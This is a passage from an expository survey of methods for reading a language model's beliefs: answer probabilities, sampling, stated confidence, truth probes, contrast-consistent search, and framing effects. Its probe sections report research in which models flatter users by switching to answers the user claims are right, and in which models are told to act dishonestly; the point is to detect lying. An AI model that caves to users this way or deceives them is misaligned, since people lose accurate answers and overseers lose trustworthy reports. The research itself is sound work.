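Long answers score lower simply because their scores are products of more numbers below one. A common correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for "Tanganyika" is 0.6, the square root of 0.36. Zhang and colleagues don't use it, because the result is no longer the probability that the model would write the answer. They accept that their own score, δ, therefore depends on the length and structure of the phrasings on the list, and they don't present it as a belief independent of wording.

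The text before the answer can matter even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, and measured the geometric-mean probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. That prompt added no information about the subject. Most of the increase came from its instruction about how to answer, probably because a model given only the question is more likely to write a full sentence than a short answer. The ranking of answers also changed, and the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%.

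### Counting answers over repeated samples

If a model says yes in 60 of 100 new conversations, this readout gives 60%, with a standard error of about five percentage points. With more samples at temperature 1, the frequency approaches the total probability of all replies that mean yes, including long replies that the first token's probability doesn't capture.

For short replies, sampling and token probabilities should roughly agree. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) found fairly small discrepancies between the two when ChatGPT graded academic research. But the token probabilities varied somewhat when the same query was repeated. A score of three stars had a probability of 90% on one occasion and 82% on another.

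How often a model gives an answer also doesn't measure how confident it is in that answer. Someone who is 70% sure that Tanganyika is deeper, and has to answer yes or no, does best by saying yes every time. A model that always says yes may likewise be only 70% sure.

Models can fail to vary their answers even when told to. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to output A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls, even though it gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. For some distributions they tested, the gap between the top two options was so wide that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about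 17, and OpenAI's limit was 2.

Training is part of the reason a model's samples don't match the distribution it was asked for. Jang and colleagues measured this mismatch in OLMo 2, whose developers released the model at every stage of training. On their scale, 0 means that the samples match the requested distribution perfectly and 1 means that they don't overlap with it. The average mismatch was 0.236 after pretraining, rose at each later stage, and ended at 0.442. If a model gives the same answer every time, this may therefore partly reflect how its developers trained it to respond.

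### Asking for a number

A stated probability is a number the model writes when asked how likely something is, so a model can express 70% confidence without varying its answers. In the best models that *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many answers.

The stated number is still sampled text, so a model that writes "95%" might almost as easily have written "75%". *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. If the first digit is 9 with a probability of 0.6 and 7 with a probability of 0.4, and the second is certain to be 5, the average is 10 × (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7) + 5, or 87%. With Qwen3-32B, this worked about as well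 as sampling the stated number repeatedly.

Stated probabilities may have little to do with token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the average log-probability of an answer's tokens accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence the model stated in that answer. The stated confidence correlated at 0.63 between two runs, so it was not random. The link to token probability may be weak because an answer's token probability falls whenever there are several good ways to word it, even if the model is certain of the fact.

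The stated number is not clearly the better measure. When Kim and Kang replaced a model's answer with one they had chosen, its stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to favour the model's own mistakes. They also compared how well stated and token confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt used for the token score clearly reversed which measure did better.

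### Sorting free text with a judge

An experimenter can also let the model reply as it would to any user, and then have a person or another program sort the reply into "yes", "no", "it depends" or "refused". This comes closest to ordinary use, but the person or program judging the reply can make mistakes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested several automatic judges on 2,070 hand-labelled replies to opinion questions. Searching for the text of the options classified 55% correctly. An off-the-shelf language model classified 35% correctly with no examples and 72% with four. After training on 80 labelled replies it reached 96%, and after 1,000 it reached 99%. A good judge can therefore be trained with few labelled replies, but someone has to check its accuracy against labelled replies.

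Free text also lets the model reason before it gives a verdict, so the verdict may not be a first-pass answer. The judge can record whether the verdict came before any reasoning.

### Telling doubt from inconsistency

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed a survey method that samples a model's replies repeatedly and sorts them. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The other 680 posed hard choices, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

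They defined the likelihood of an action as the total probability of every reply that expresses a preference for it, in any wording. They could not add up the probabilities of all such replies in practice, and several companies did not reveal token probabilities, so they sampled replies at temperature 1 and used a set of rules to map each one to an action. They asked about every scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the actions, and weighted the forms equally in the average.

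Two models can choose an action equally often on average but behave very differently. Suppose one model splits its answers evenly on all six forms of a question, while another always picks whichever action is listed first. Both choose each action half the time overall. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish them by calculating the entropy of the answers to each form, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 for a unanimous answer, about 0.72 for an 80/20 split and 1 for an even split. Averaged over the six forms, the entropy is 1 for the undecided model and 0 for the one that follows the order. They also calculate the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to each form and the overall average, which is 0 for the undecided model and 1 for the other. The two quantities add up to the entropy of the overall average, so they show how much of a model's apparent uncertainty is doubt and how much is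 inconsistency between forms.

Even on the easy scenarios, some of the weakest models looked uncertain overall, but for different reasons. Three small OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the form of the question, while small models from Google and BigScience were about equally unsure with every form. On the hard scenarios most models were uncertain, but GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and a few others usually had a clear preference.

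Some details of the procedure make the results harder to interpret. If a model gave no valid reply to one form of a scenario, the researchers entered 50%, which makes a refusal look like an even split. They also took only five samples per form for easy scenarios and ten for hard ones. A model that picks an action 90% of the time will pick it all five times in 59% of sets of five, so it will often look unanimous. Chance differences between small sets can also look like inconsistency.

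### When readouts disagree

Early evidence that different ways of testing a model's knowledge can give different results came from linguistics. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing what a model knows about English. For example, one method checked whether the model gave "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" after "The archer released the", while the other asked the model which of the two words was more likely to come next. Across four tasks and six models, the direct probabilities usually gave better results. The correlation between the methods weakened as the task and prompt became less like plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

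Model size affects which method is more accurate, but the two still disagree in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Models with at least 70 billion parameters judged grammar more accurately when asked, while smaller ones did better when their judgments were read directly from their probabilities. Agreement between the methods was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's replies also predicted its own sentence probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, so asking gave no special access to the model's internals. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the methods often disagreed and that neither was consistently better.

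These results don't establish direct probability as the measure of belief. Although the probability of a sentence is a natural guide to whether a model treats it as good English, it is a poor guide to whether the model treats it as true, because a popular myth can be a very probable continuation.

Wang and colleagues compared the multiple-choice option with the most probable first token against the option the model chose in its written reply. On opinion questions, the two differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the difference but not all of it. When the prompt included a sample answer reading "Answer: C", the largest model's most probable first token was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. For five of the six models, written answers were also more robust to shuffling the options.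 *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, also found written answers more robust, except in a model whose first tokens and written answers already matched.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight readouts on ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families that had to predict how particular people would answer political surveys. They changed the labels and order of the options and measured how often the predictions still agreed, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Allowing only valid options as the first token raised this to 0.53. Making the model write one valid option in a fixed format gave 0.74, and sorting free-text answers gave 0.76. Because the task was to imitate other people, the figures are weak evidence about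 the models' own opinions, but they show how much a measured answer can depend on the readout.

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) reports a different kind of disagreement in open models from the first half of that year. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a fair die lands on a given face, and called the reply its "Stated Answer". They also had it continue a text ending "The die lands on face", and called the probabilities of the next token its "Revealed Belief". Many models gave the correct 1/6 when asked, but put too much probability on face 1 in the continuation. When the text mentioned that the roll was even, the models correctly gave odd faces almost no probability in the continuation, but their stated answers were often wrong.

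The name "Revealed Belief" overstates what the continuations measure. A model completing a story about a die may be following what people tend to write, just as a novelist can write that a die came up six without thinking six more likely than one. Jang and colleagues later found a similar gap in GPT-4o between describing a distribution and sampling from it, and they cite a coin-flip experiment that found the same. Naming the outcome of a die roll or coin flip is a different task from estimating its probability, so a mismatch need not mean that the model holds two conflicting beliefs. But when the readouts agree, that is some evidence for a belief-like disposition.

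### When a company exposes only text

Anyone with a model's weights can use all five readouts. Users of a commercial model depend on what its developer chooses to return.

| Readout | Text with probabilities of the top tokens | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Works if the answers are among the tokens returned | Only an estimate, from repeated samples |
| Whole completion | Usually only for text the model itself wrote | Not available |
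| Frequency over samples | Available | Available |
| Stated probability | Available, and can be averaged over digits | Available, as a single number or an average of several |
| Free text with a judge | Available | Available |

Access to probabilities has shrunk. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped giving the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company has not returned token probabilities for any of its reasoning models, including its first, o1-preview. A user who posted in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* in January 2026 got them from those two models by turning reasoning off, but lost them when requiring a fixed output format. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, a user reports getting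 them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Prefilling is not always possible either. Some Anthropic models return an error if a user tries it, according to the company's documentation page *Create a Message Batch*.

An experimenter who sees only the model's text can still ask the lake question many times, reword it, ask for a probability and sort the replies. Repeated sampling at least partly makes up for the missing token probabilities, although a rare answer may take hundreds of calls to appear. Hidden reasoning is harder to work around, because if a model reasons before its first visible word and the user can't turn this off, none of the readouts gives a first-pass answer.

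## Reading a belief from a model's internal activity

A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its activations as well as its answers. If the model has a belief about whether Lake Tanganyika is deeper than Lake Malawi, its activations might reveal that belief before it answers, or even while it writes something false. The usual tool is a truth probe, a probe trained to predict from the activations whether a statement the model reads is true.

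### Training a truth probe

Training starts with statements that everyone agrees are true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 of them on six topics, about half true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") and half false ("The hyena has a freshwater habitat"). The experimenter runs each statement through the model and records the list of numbers that one layer computes for the last word, because only that list can reflect the whole statement. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used late layers because a model probably has to work out a sentence's grammar before it can assess whether the sentence is true.

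The experimenter then trains a classifier to predict the labels "true" and "false" from these lists. The simplest kind is linear. If h is the list of numbers for a statement, a linear probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a list with one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model doesn't change. In a toy case with two numbers, where h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = 0, the sum is 2 and p is 0.88. Researchers call w a truth direction because p rises as the activations move in that direction.

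The last step is to test the probe on a topic that was not in its training data. If a probe trained on cities, companies and inventions can also identify true statements about animals, it has detected something that these topics share. Azaria and Mitchell ran this test on one of Meta's early models, using a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated it on LLaMA 30B, a larger Meta model, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on capital cities. The figure for capitals overstates how well the probe works on new topics, because many of the same facts appear in the training statements about cities.

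### Searching for truth without labels

Labels limit a probe to what people already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. The experimenter completes each yes-or-no question with both answers. In the lake example, x+ is the question followed by "Yes" and x− is the question followed by "No". Exactly one of the two is true, whichever lake is deeper.

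The method first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then looks for a probe that makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + [min{p(x+), p(x−)}]²

The first term is a penalty for probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that assigned 0.5 to every answer would avoid this penalty, so the second term adds another unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. If a probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, which total 0.05. If it assigns 0.5 to both, the total is 0.25. The final estimate that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p(x+), the probability assigned to "Yes", and 1 − p(x−), where p(x−) is the probability assigned to "No". In the first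 case, this is 0.85.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one option, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that activations can be a better guide than answers when the prompt misleads a model.

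But nothing in the formula refers to truth. A probe that gives 1 to every false answer and 0 to every true one does just as well as a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues therefore measured each probe's accuracy both ways round and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50%. The formula also rewards overconfidence. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent but have a loss of 0.16, against 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so the output can't be read as the model's degree of confidence.

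Truth is not the only feature that can satisfy the formula. Any feature that one member of each pair has and the other lacks can do so, such as "most people would agree with this". Levinstein and Herrmann point out that, for any claim x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P plus the probability that x is false or lacks P equals 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" is therefore as coherent as a probe for "true". According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is the wording, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

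### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The labelled probes had seen almost no negations in training. Their accuracy on general science fell from 81–83% for ordinary statements to 37–41% for negated ones, which is worse than guessing. For statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. They then trained new probes on the ordinary versions of the science statements and on 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated science statements was still only 53–60%.

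The CCS probes, trained on pairs of a sentence and its negation, did no better. They achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50–57%. In the last layer, they gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. They had learned to detect "not", the kind of shortcut that subtracting the averages was meant to prevent.

These numbers come from a 2023 model and are weak evidence about later probes. The accompanying conceptual argument has held up better. Training a probe with labels requires statements whose truth is settled, and among those, truth nearly always goes together with being widely believed, appearing in textbooks and being easy to check online. Better training data can separate some of these properties, for example by including popular myths, which are widely believed but false. Separating the rest often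 requires disputed statements, which nobody can label. A probe trained on statements about lakes and capitals will return a number for "Voting should be compulsory", but it would be hard to show whether that number measures the model's view or the claim's popularity.

### What later probes achieved

Later researchers made good progress on negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures how well probes handle it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Probes trained on a model's activations for ordinary statements in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated statements, while probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that this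 kind of failure occurs because activations contain one direction that separates true from false however a sentence is worded, and another that reverses when the sentence is negated. Training a probe only on statements without negation does not teach it to distinguish the two directions.

*Social Priors* (2026) used Bürger's method to find a general truth direction in Qwen3-32B, then applied it unchanged in 15 models to 200 statements it had not been trained on. AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. That is a large improvement on results from 2023, though less impressive if errors have serious consequences. At a threshold that accepted only 1% of false statements, the probe typically recognized just half of the true ones.

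The remaining failures depend more on the situation in which a model speaks than on the subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But when the model flattered its user, these probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To produce flattery, the researchers asked science and maths questions twice, the second time with a note in which the user claimed expertise and stated a different answer. They counted the model as lying if it switched to the user's answer.

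A probe trained on all the kinds together did detect this flattery, so the information was in the activations. But someone who had not thought to include flattery in the training data would have missed it. The result also depends on treating the model's first answer as its belief. A model that is told by a mathematics PhD that the answer is A may have been persuaded. If so, its new answer is not a lie, and a probe should not flag it.

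### Four standards for a belief-like state

In a later paper, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, set out four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. One reason to credit a model with beliefs is that true beliefs would help explain why it performs so well. The probe that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt from Azaria and Mitchell's design meets this standard fairly well on ordinary statements, with 69–97% accuracy on new topics.

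A probe is coherent if its readings are logically consistent with each other. If it rates "Tanganyika is deeper than Malawi" as very likely, it should give the same rating to "Malawi is shallower than Tanganyika" and a low one to "Tanganyika is not deeper than Malawi". Its ratings should also be consistent for combinations such as "Tanganyika is deeper than Malawi and Paris is in France". The rebuilt probe fails this test because it handles "not" poorly. Coherence alone is not enough, however. The CCS probe on LLaMA gave a sentence and its negation probabilities that summed to almost exactly 1, but it was barely better than chance at telling which was true.

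Uniformity means that one method of reading works across subjects. Ying and colleagues' probes transfer well from definitions to fiction, but badly to flattery. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard for practical reasons. If a model tracked truth differently for geography and arithmetic, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use a probe trained on geography to find out what it believed about arithmetic.

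Use means that the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to write. A probe's accuracy can't establish this. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and based entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and keeps buying the shares he recommends. A probe could likewise extract an accurate verdict from information that the model never uses as a belief.

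To test whether a model uses an internal state, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, as researchers did with the board in Othello-GPT. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. The experimenter shifts the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the $75 player on the grounds that it is cheaper, it was using that state. The test is harder to design for belief than for a board game, because how a belief affects behaviour depends on the model's aims. The same true belief would help a model inform its user or deceive them.

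Ying and colleagues ran such a test on a smaller Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. They shifted the activations along a truth direction and measured how much more probable the correct answer was than a wrong one, on a logarithmic scale. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, which was accurate across every kind, reduced it by 0.07. Both effects were small and seldom changed the model's answer. Still, the general direction failed this test of use, even though it best meets the standards of accuracy and uniformity. The researchers suggest that it may be a blend of narrower directions, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model writes.

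### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

The same question about use arises when a probe does better than the model's own answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. Its measure, K, pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The paper calls knowledge hidden when a score based on activations gives a higher K than any score based on token probabilities.

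One question in the study asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Token probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, its probability of "True" was higher for the correct answer in five. A linear probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

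Across about 1,700 questions and three models, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on token probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the list. If those rankings reflect stored facts, a model can store a fact that appears in neither its first answer nor 1,000 sampled answers.

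There are two reasons to be careful about calling this belief. First, the probe learned from some 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds as the test questions (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), while the token probabilities had no such training. The probe never saw the facts it was tested on, but it may have learned general signs of a correct answer that the model doesn't use. Second, Gekhman and colleagues did not edit the activations to see whether the model's answers would change. If the probe picks "Volvo Buses" but the model never writes it, that verdict has a weak claim to meet the standard of use, and may be closer to a prediction by the probe than to a belief of the model.

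### Truth or agreement?

Even if a truth direction affects what a model writes, it may represent something broader than truth. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They then found the direction along which the model's activations varied most. In layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with whether the model supported or opposed the statement.

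The researchers found this direction without using any factual questions. But when the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, positions along it correlated at 0.995 with positions along a direction derived from those alphabet questions. The first direction also aligned with the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. The researchers conclude that the model represents "good" and "true" largely on one scale, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis.

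Their interventions suggest that the scale guides judgement. Pushing the activations towards agreement or disagreement changed the model's verdicts, and its written reasoning changed to match. In one case, the model wrote that i comes before h to support the claim that "ice" comes before "house". All eight models they tested behaved similarly. The effect appeared whether the model had to reply with a letter or with a rating from 0 to 9, and the interventions did not affect choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana", so the effect was not just a preference for particular words.

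This is a problem for measuring belief, since a model can agree with a claim because it has stored the fact, because the claim sounds admirable, or because the user wants to hear it. In the smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than it matched the facts, as one would expect if it measures agreement. Lu and colleagues also predict that the axis should matter little when a question doesn't call for a verdict, as with "3 + 8 = ?". That may partly explain why Ying and colleagues' general direction did so little to help a model name the right person or place.

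### Decoding internal states into words

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, avoid the notion of truth altogether and train no probe. They ask a model a question, let it reason in writing, and take its activations at each step. They then insert these activations into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let it continue the sentence. If the continuation mentions Paris, they count Paris as present in those activations. Their measure, Belief Dominance, is the share of activations in which an answer is present:

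BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i^ℓ, b)

Here g is the written reasoning, |g| is its length in tokens, L is the number of layers and b is the answer. The term ψ is 1 if b appears in any text decoded from layer ℓ at step i, and 0 otherwise. If "Paris" appears for 60% of the activations and "New York" for 15%, Paris leads by 0.45.

That was also the median lead of the correct answer when Gemma 3 27B received plain factual questions. Mentioning a wrong answer in a neutral sentence, such as "New York is a city", reduced the lead to 0.34. Asserting the wrong answer reversed it, to −0.35. Attributing the false claim to an encyclopedia gave −0.40, and attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post gave −0.22. The measure therefore depends on what the prompt claims about the wrong answer and the source of the claim, as well as on the appearance of the words. Llama 3.3 70B was less affected. Its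 correct answers led by 0.61 on plain questions and still led by 0.21 after the false assertion.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the information in its activations. They strengthened the losing answer in the activations while the model reasoned. On factual questions, the model's preference moved in the intended direction 67–85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They counted any movement in that direction as a success, even if the model's final answer stayed the same.

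Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" more loosely than Herrmann and Levinstein do. Decoding "New York" shows that the model is processing something about New York, but the model could be rejecting the idea that New York is the capital of France. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem but may not remove it. Because the measure needs reasoning to average over, it tracks how a belief forms or changes within one conversation and can't be applied to a first-pass answer.

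### Truth directions that shift during a conversation

A probe that works in a new conversation may stop working later in the same conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed, so it scored false answers as factual. It had apparently learned something like "the right thing to say here". The researchers therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers whatever the model had been told to say.

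They next gave the model long conversations to process. One was about whether it was conscious. In another, the chatbot explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Even with the improved probe, readings for questions on the conversation's topic reversed, while readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 78% to zero on questions about chakras and from 99% to 95% on general science. CCS probes did worse than the improved probe, often scoring below chance even on general science after a long conversation.

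Gemma had not written these conversations, but having them in its context window was enough to change the readings. When the text was an argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed them. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings reflect the role the model is playing rather than a deeper change in what it believes. The context also changed the effects of interventions, and one that made the model say "yes" more often in a new conversation made it say "no" more often after the conversation about chakras.

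Role-play does not always have this effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin and probed it on false claims they would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The model played the characters convincingly, but even after training on 300 in-character answers per character, its readings for these claims had moved only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. When challenged, the model maintained these claims 14% of the time. The role still had some effect on the readings, which were higher for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for falsehoods the character would have rejected.

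The two results may differ because of what was in the context window. The chakra conversation already contained assertions like the ones the probe was tested on, whereas a description of Darwin identifies the speaker without mentioning the aether. The position at which the probe reads the activations could also matter. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own answer. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement from the user, though their results barely changed when they moved the statement into the model's turn.

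### Belief, coming answer or context

A probe that rates "Tanganyika is deeper than Malawi" as true could be detecting what the model believes, what it is about to say, or what is true according to the conversation so far. All three agree in a new conversation with an honest model, so an experimenter has to test cases where they differ.

One way to test whether a probe tracks what the model is about to say is to tell the model to answer questions about lakes falsely. If the reading reverses along with the answer, the probe was tracking the answer, as the first opposite-day probe seems to have done. Researchers have also built probes to predict a model's final answer before it finishes reasoning, so its internal activity certainly contains information about the coming answer. Ying and colleagues ran a test similar to the lake one by telling a model to pretend to be dishonest. They scored the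 probes on whether a statement fitted that instruction, so a probe for plain truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for compliance near 1. Their ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither.

If the reading passes that test, the experimenter can paste in the false report about Lake Malawi's depth and ask for an honest answer. If the reading now reverses, it depends on the context. It may still measure belief, because the instance may have accepted the report and formed a new belief. Asking the model to plan a dive would help show whether it has accepted the report or is only playing along. A reading that stays the same through the false report, the instruction to lie and a long conversation about something else is the best sign that the verdict comes from the weights.

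Even then, the probe reads the verdict from activations rather than weights, and a model has no activations until someone gives it text. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that posing a question may itself change the state they are trying to measure, which is the same problem Gertler raised with the wiggling toes. A single reading can't show whether the model had stored a fact about Tanganyika or worked it out while processing the sentence.

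## How the framing of a question changes the answer

Lampinen and colleagues needed a long conversation about chakras to reverse a probe's readings. A written answer can change with much less, such as a swap in the order of two options. Reframing a question is therefore an easy way to test a belief-like disposition, and it requires no access to a model's weights. But it isn't obvious how to interpret a changed answer, and survey researchers were arguing about this with people's answers long before language models existed.

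### Opinions that people form when asked

Between 1956 and 1960, American researchers interviewed the same people three times about political issues, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides from one interview to the next, although the overall split hardly changed. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered almost at random, and he called such answers "non-attitudes". Critics replied that someone with a settled opinion can also answer a vague question differently each time.

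In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed another explanation for why trivial changes to a questionnaire can change the results. They argued that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind most readily.

Suppose 60% of a woman's considerations about compulsory voting favour it, and she answers with the majority of the first three that come to mind. If each comes to mind independently, she says yes 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). Now suppose her considerations are the same, but the question mentions fines for people who stay at home, which brings one consideration against to mind. She then says yes only if the other two are both in favour, which has a probability of 36%.

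Framing does not always have this effect on people. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) found that reframing changed the pattern of support in two of four issue areas. Zaller later reconsidered his theory and accepted that it overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

Both explanations could apply to a language model. It may have no standing view about compulsory voting, or its training text may have contained many arguments on each side, so that the prompt determines which ones influence the answer. In the second case, the model should lean towards no when the question mentions fines and towards yes when it mentions low turnout. If it has no view, its answer is more likely to depend on irrelevant details, such as which option comes first.

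Converse's test of repeating the question is less useful for models. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, whether or not it has a view. An experimenter has to change the prompt to learn much about what the model believes.

### Six ways to reframe a question

| Framing | Example | How it can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, order and scale of the options | "Yes or No?" becomes "No or Yes?" | One label or position is more likely, whatever it stands for |
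| Wording and negation | "Is Tanganyika deeper?" becomes "Is Malawi deeper?" | The words bring up different considerations or trigger a habit of agreeing |
| Forced choice or open answer | "Answer Yes or No" becomes "What do you think?" | Forcing rules out neutral and qualified answers |
| An opinion voiced by the user | "I'm sure it's Malawi" | The remark may be evidence, or may show which answer would please |
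| An assigned role | "You are a campaigner for voluntary voting" | The model answers as someone else |
| An incentive to say something else | "Write publicity for a resort on Lake Malawi" | The model has a reason to state what it does not believe |

The order of the options should never affect a model's answer. A user's opinion sometimes should, because the user may know something the model doesn't, and assigning the model a role is an explicit request for a different answer. So if the answer changes when only the order has changed, that is stronger evidence that the model has no settled view than if it changes in response to an opinion or a role.

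### Labels, order and scale

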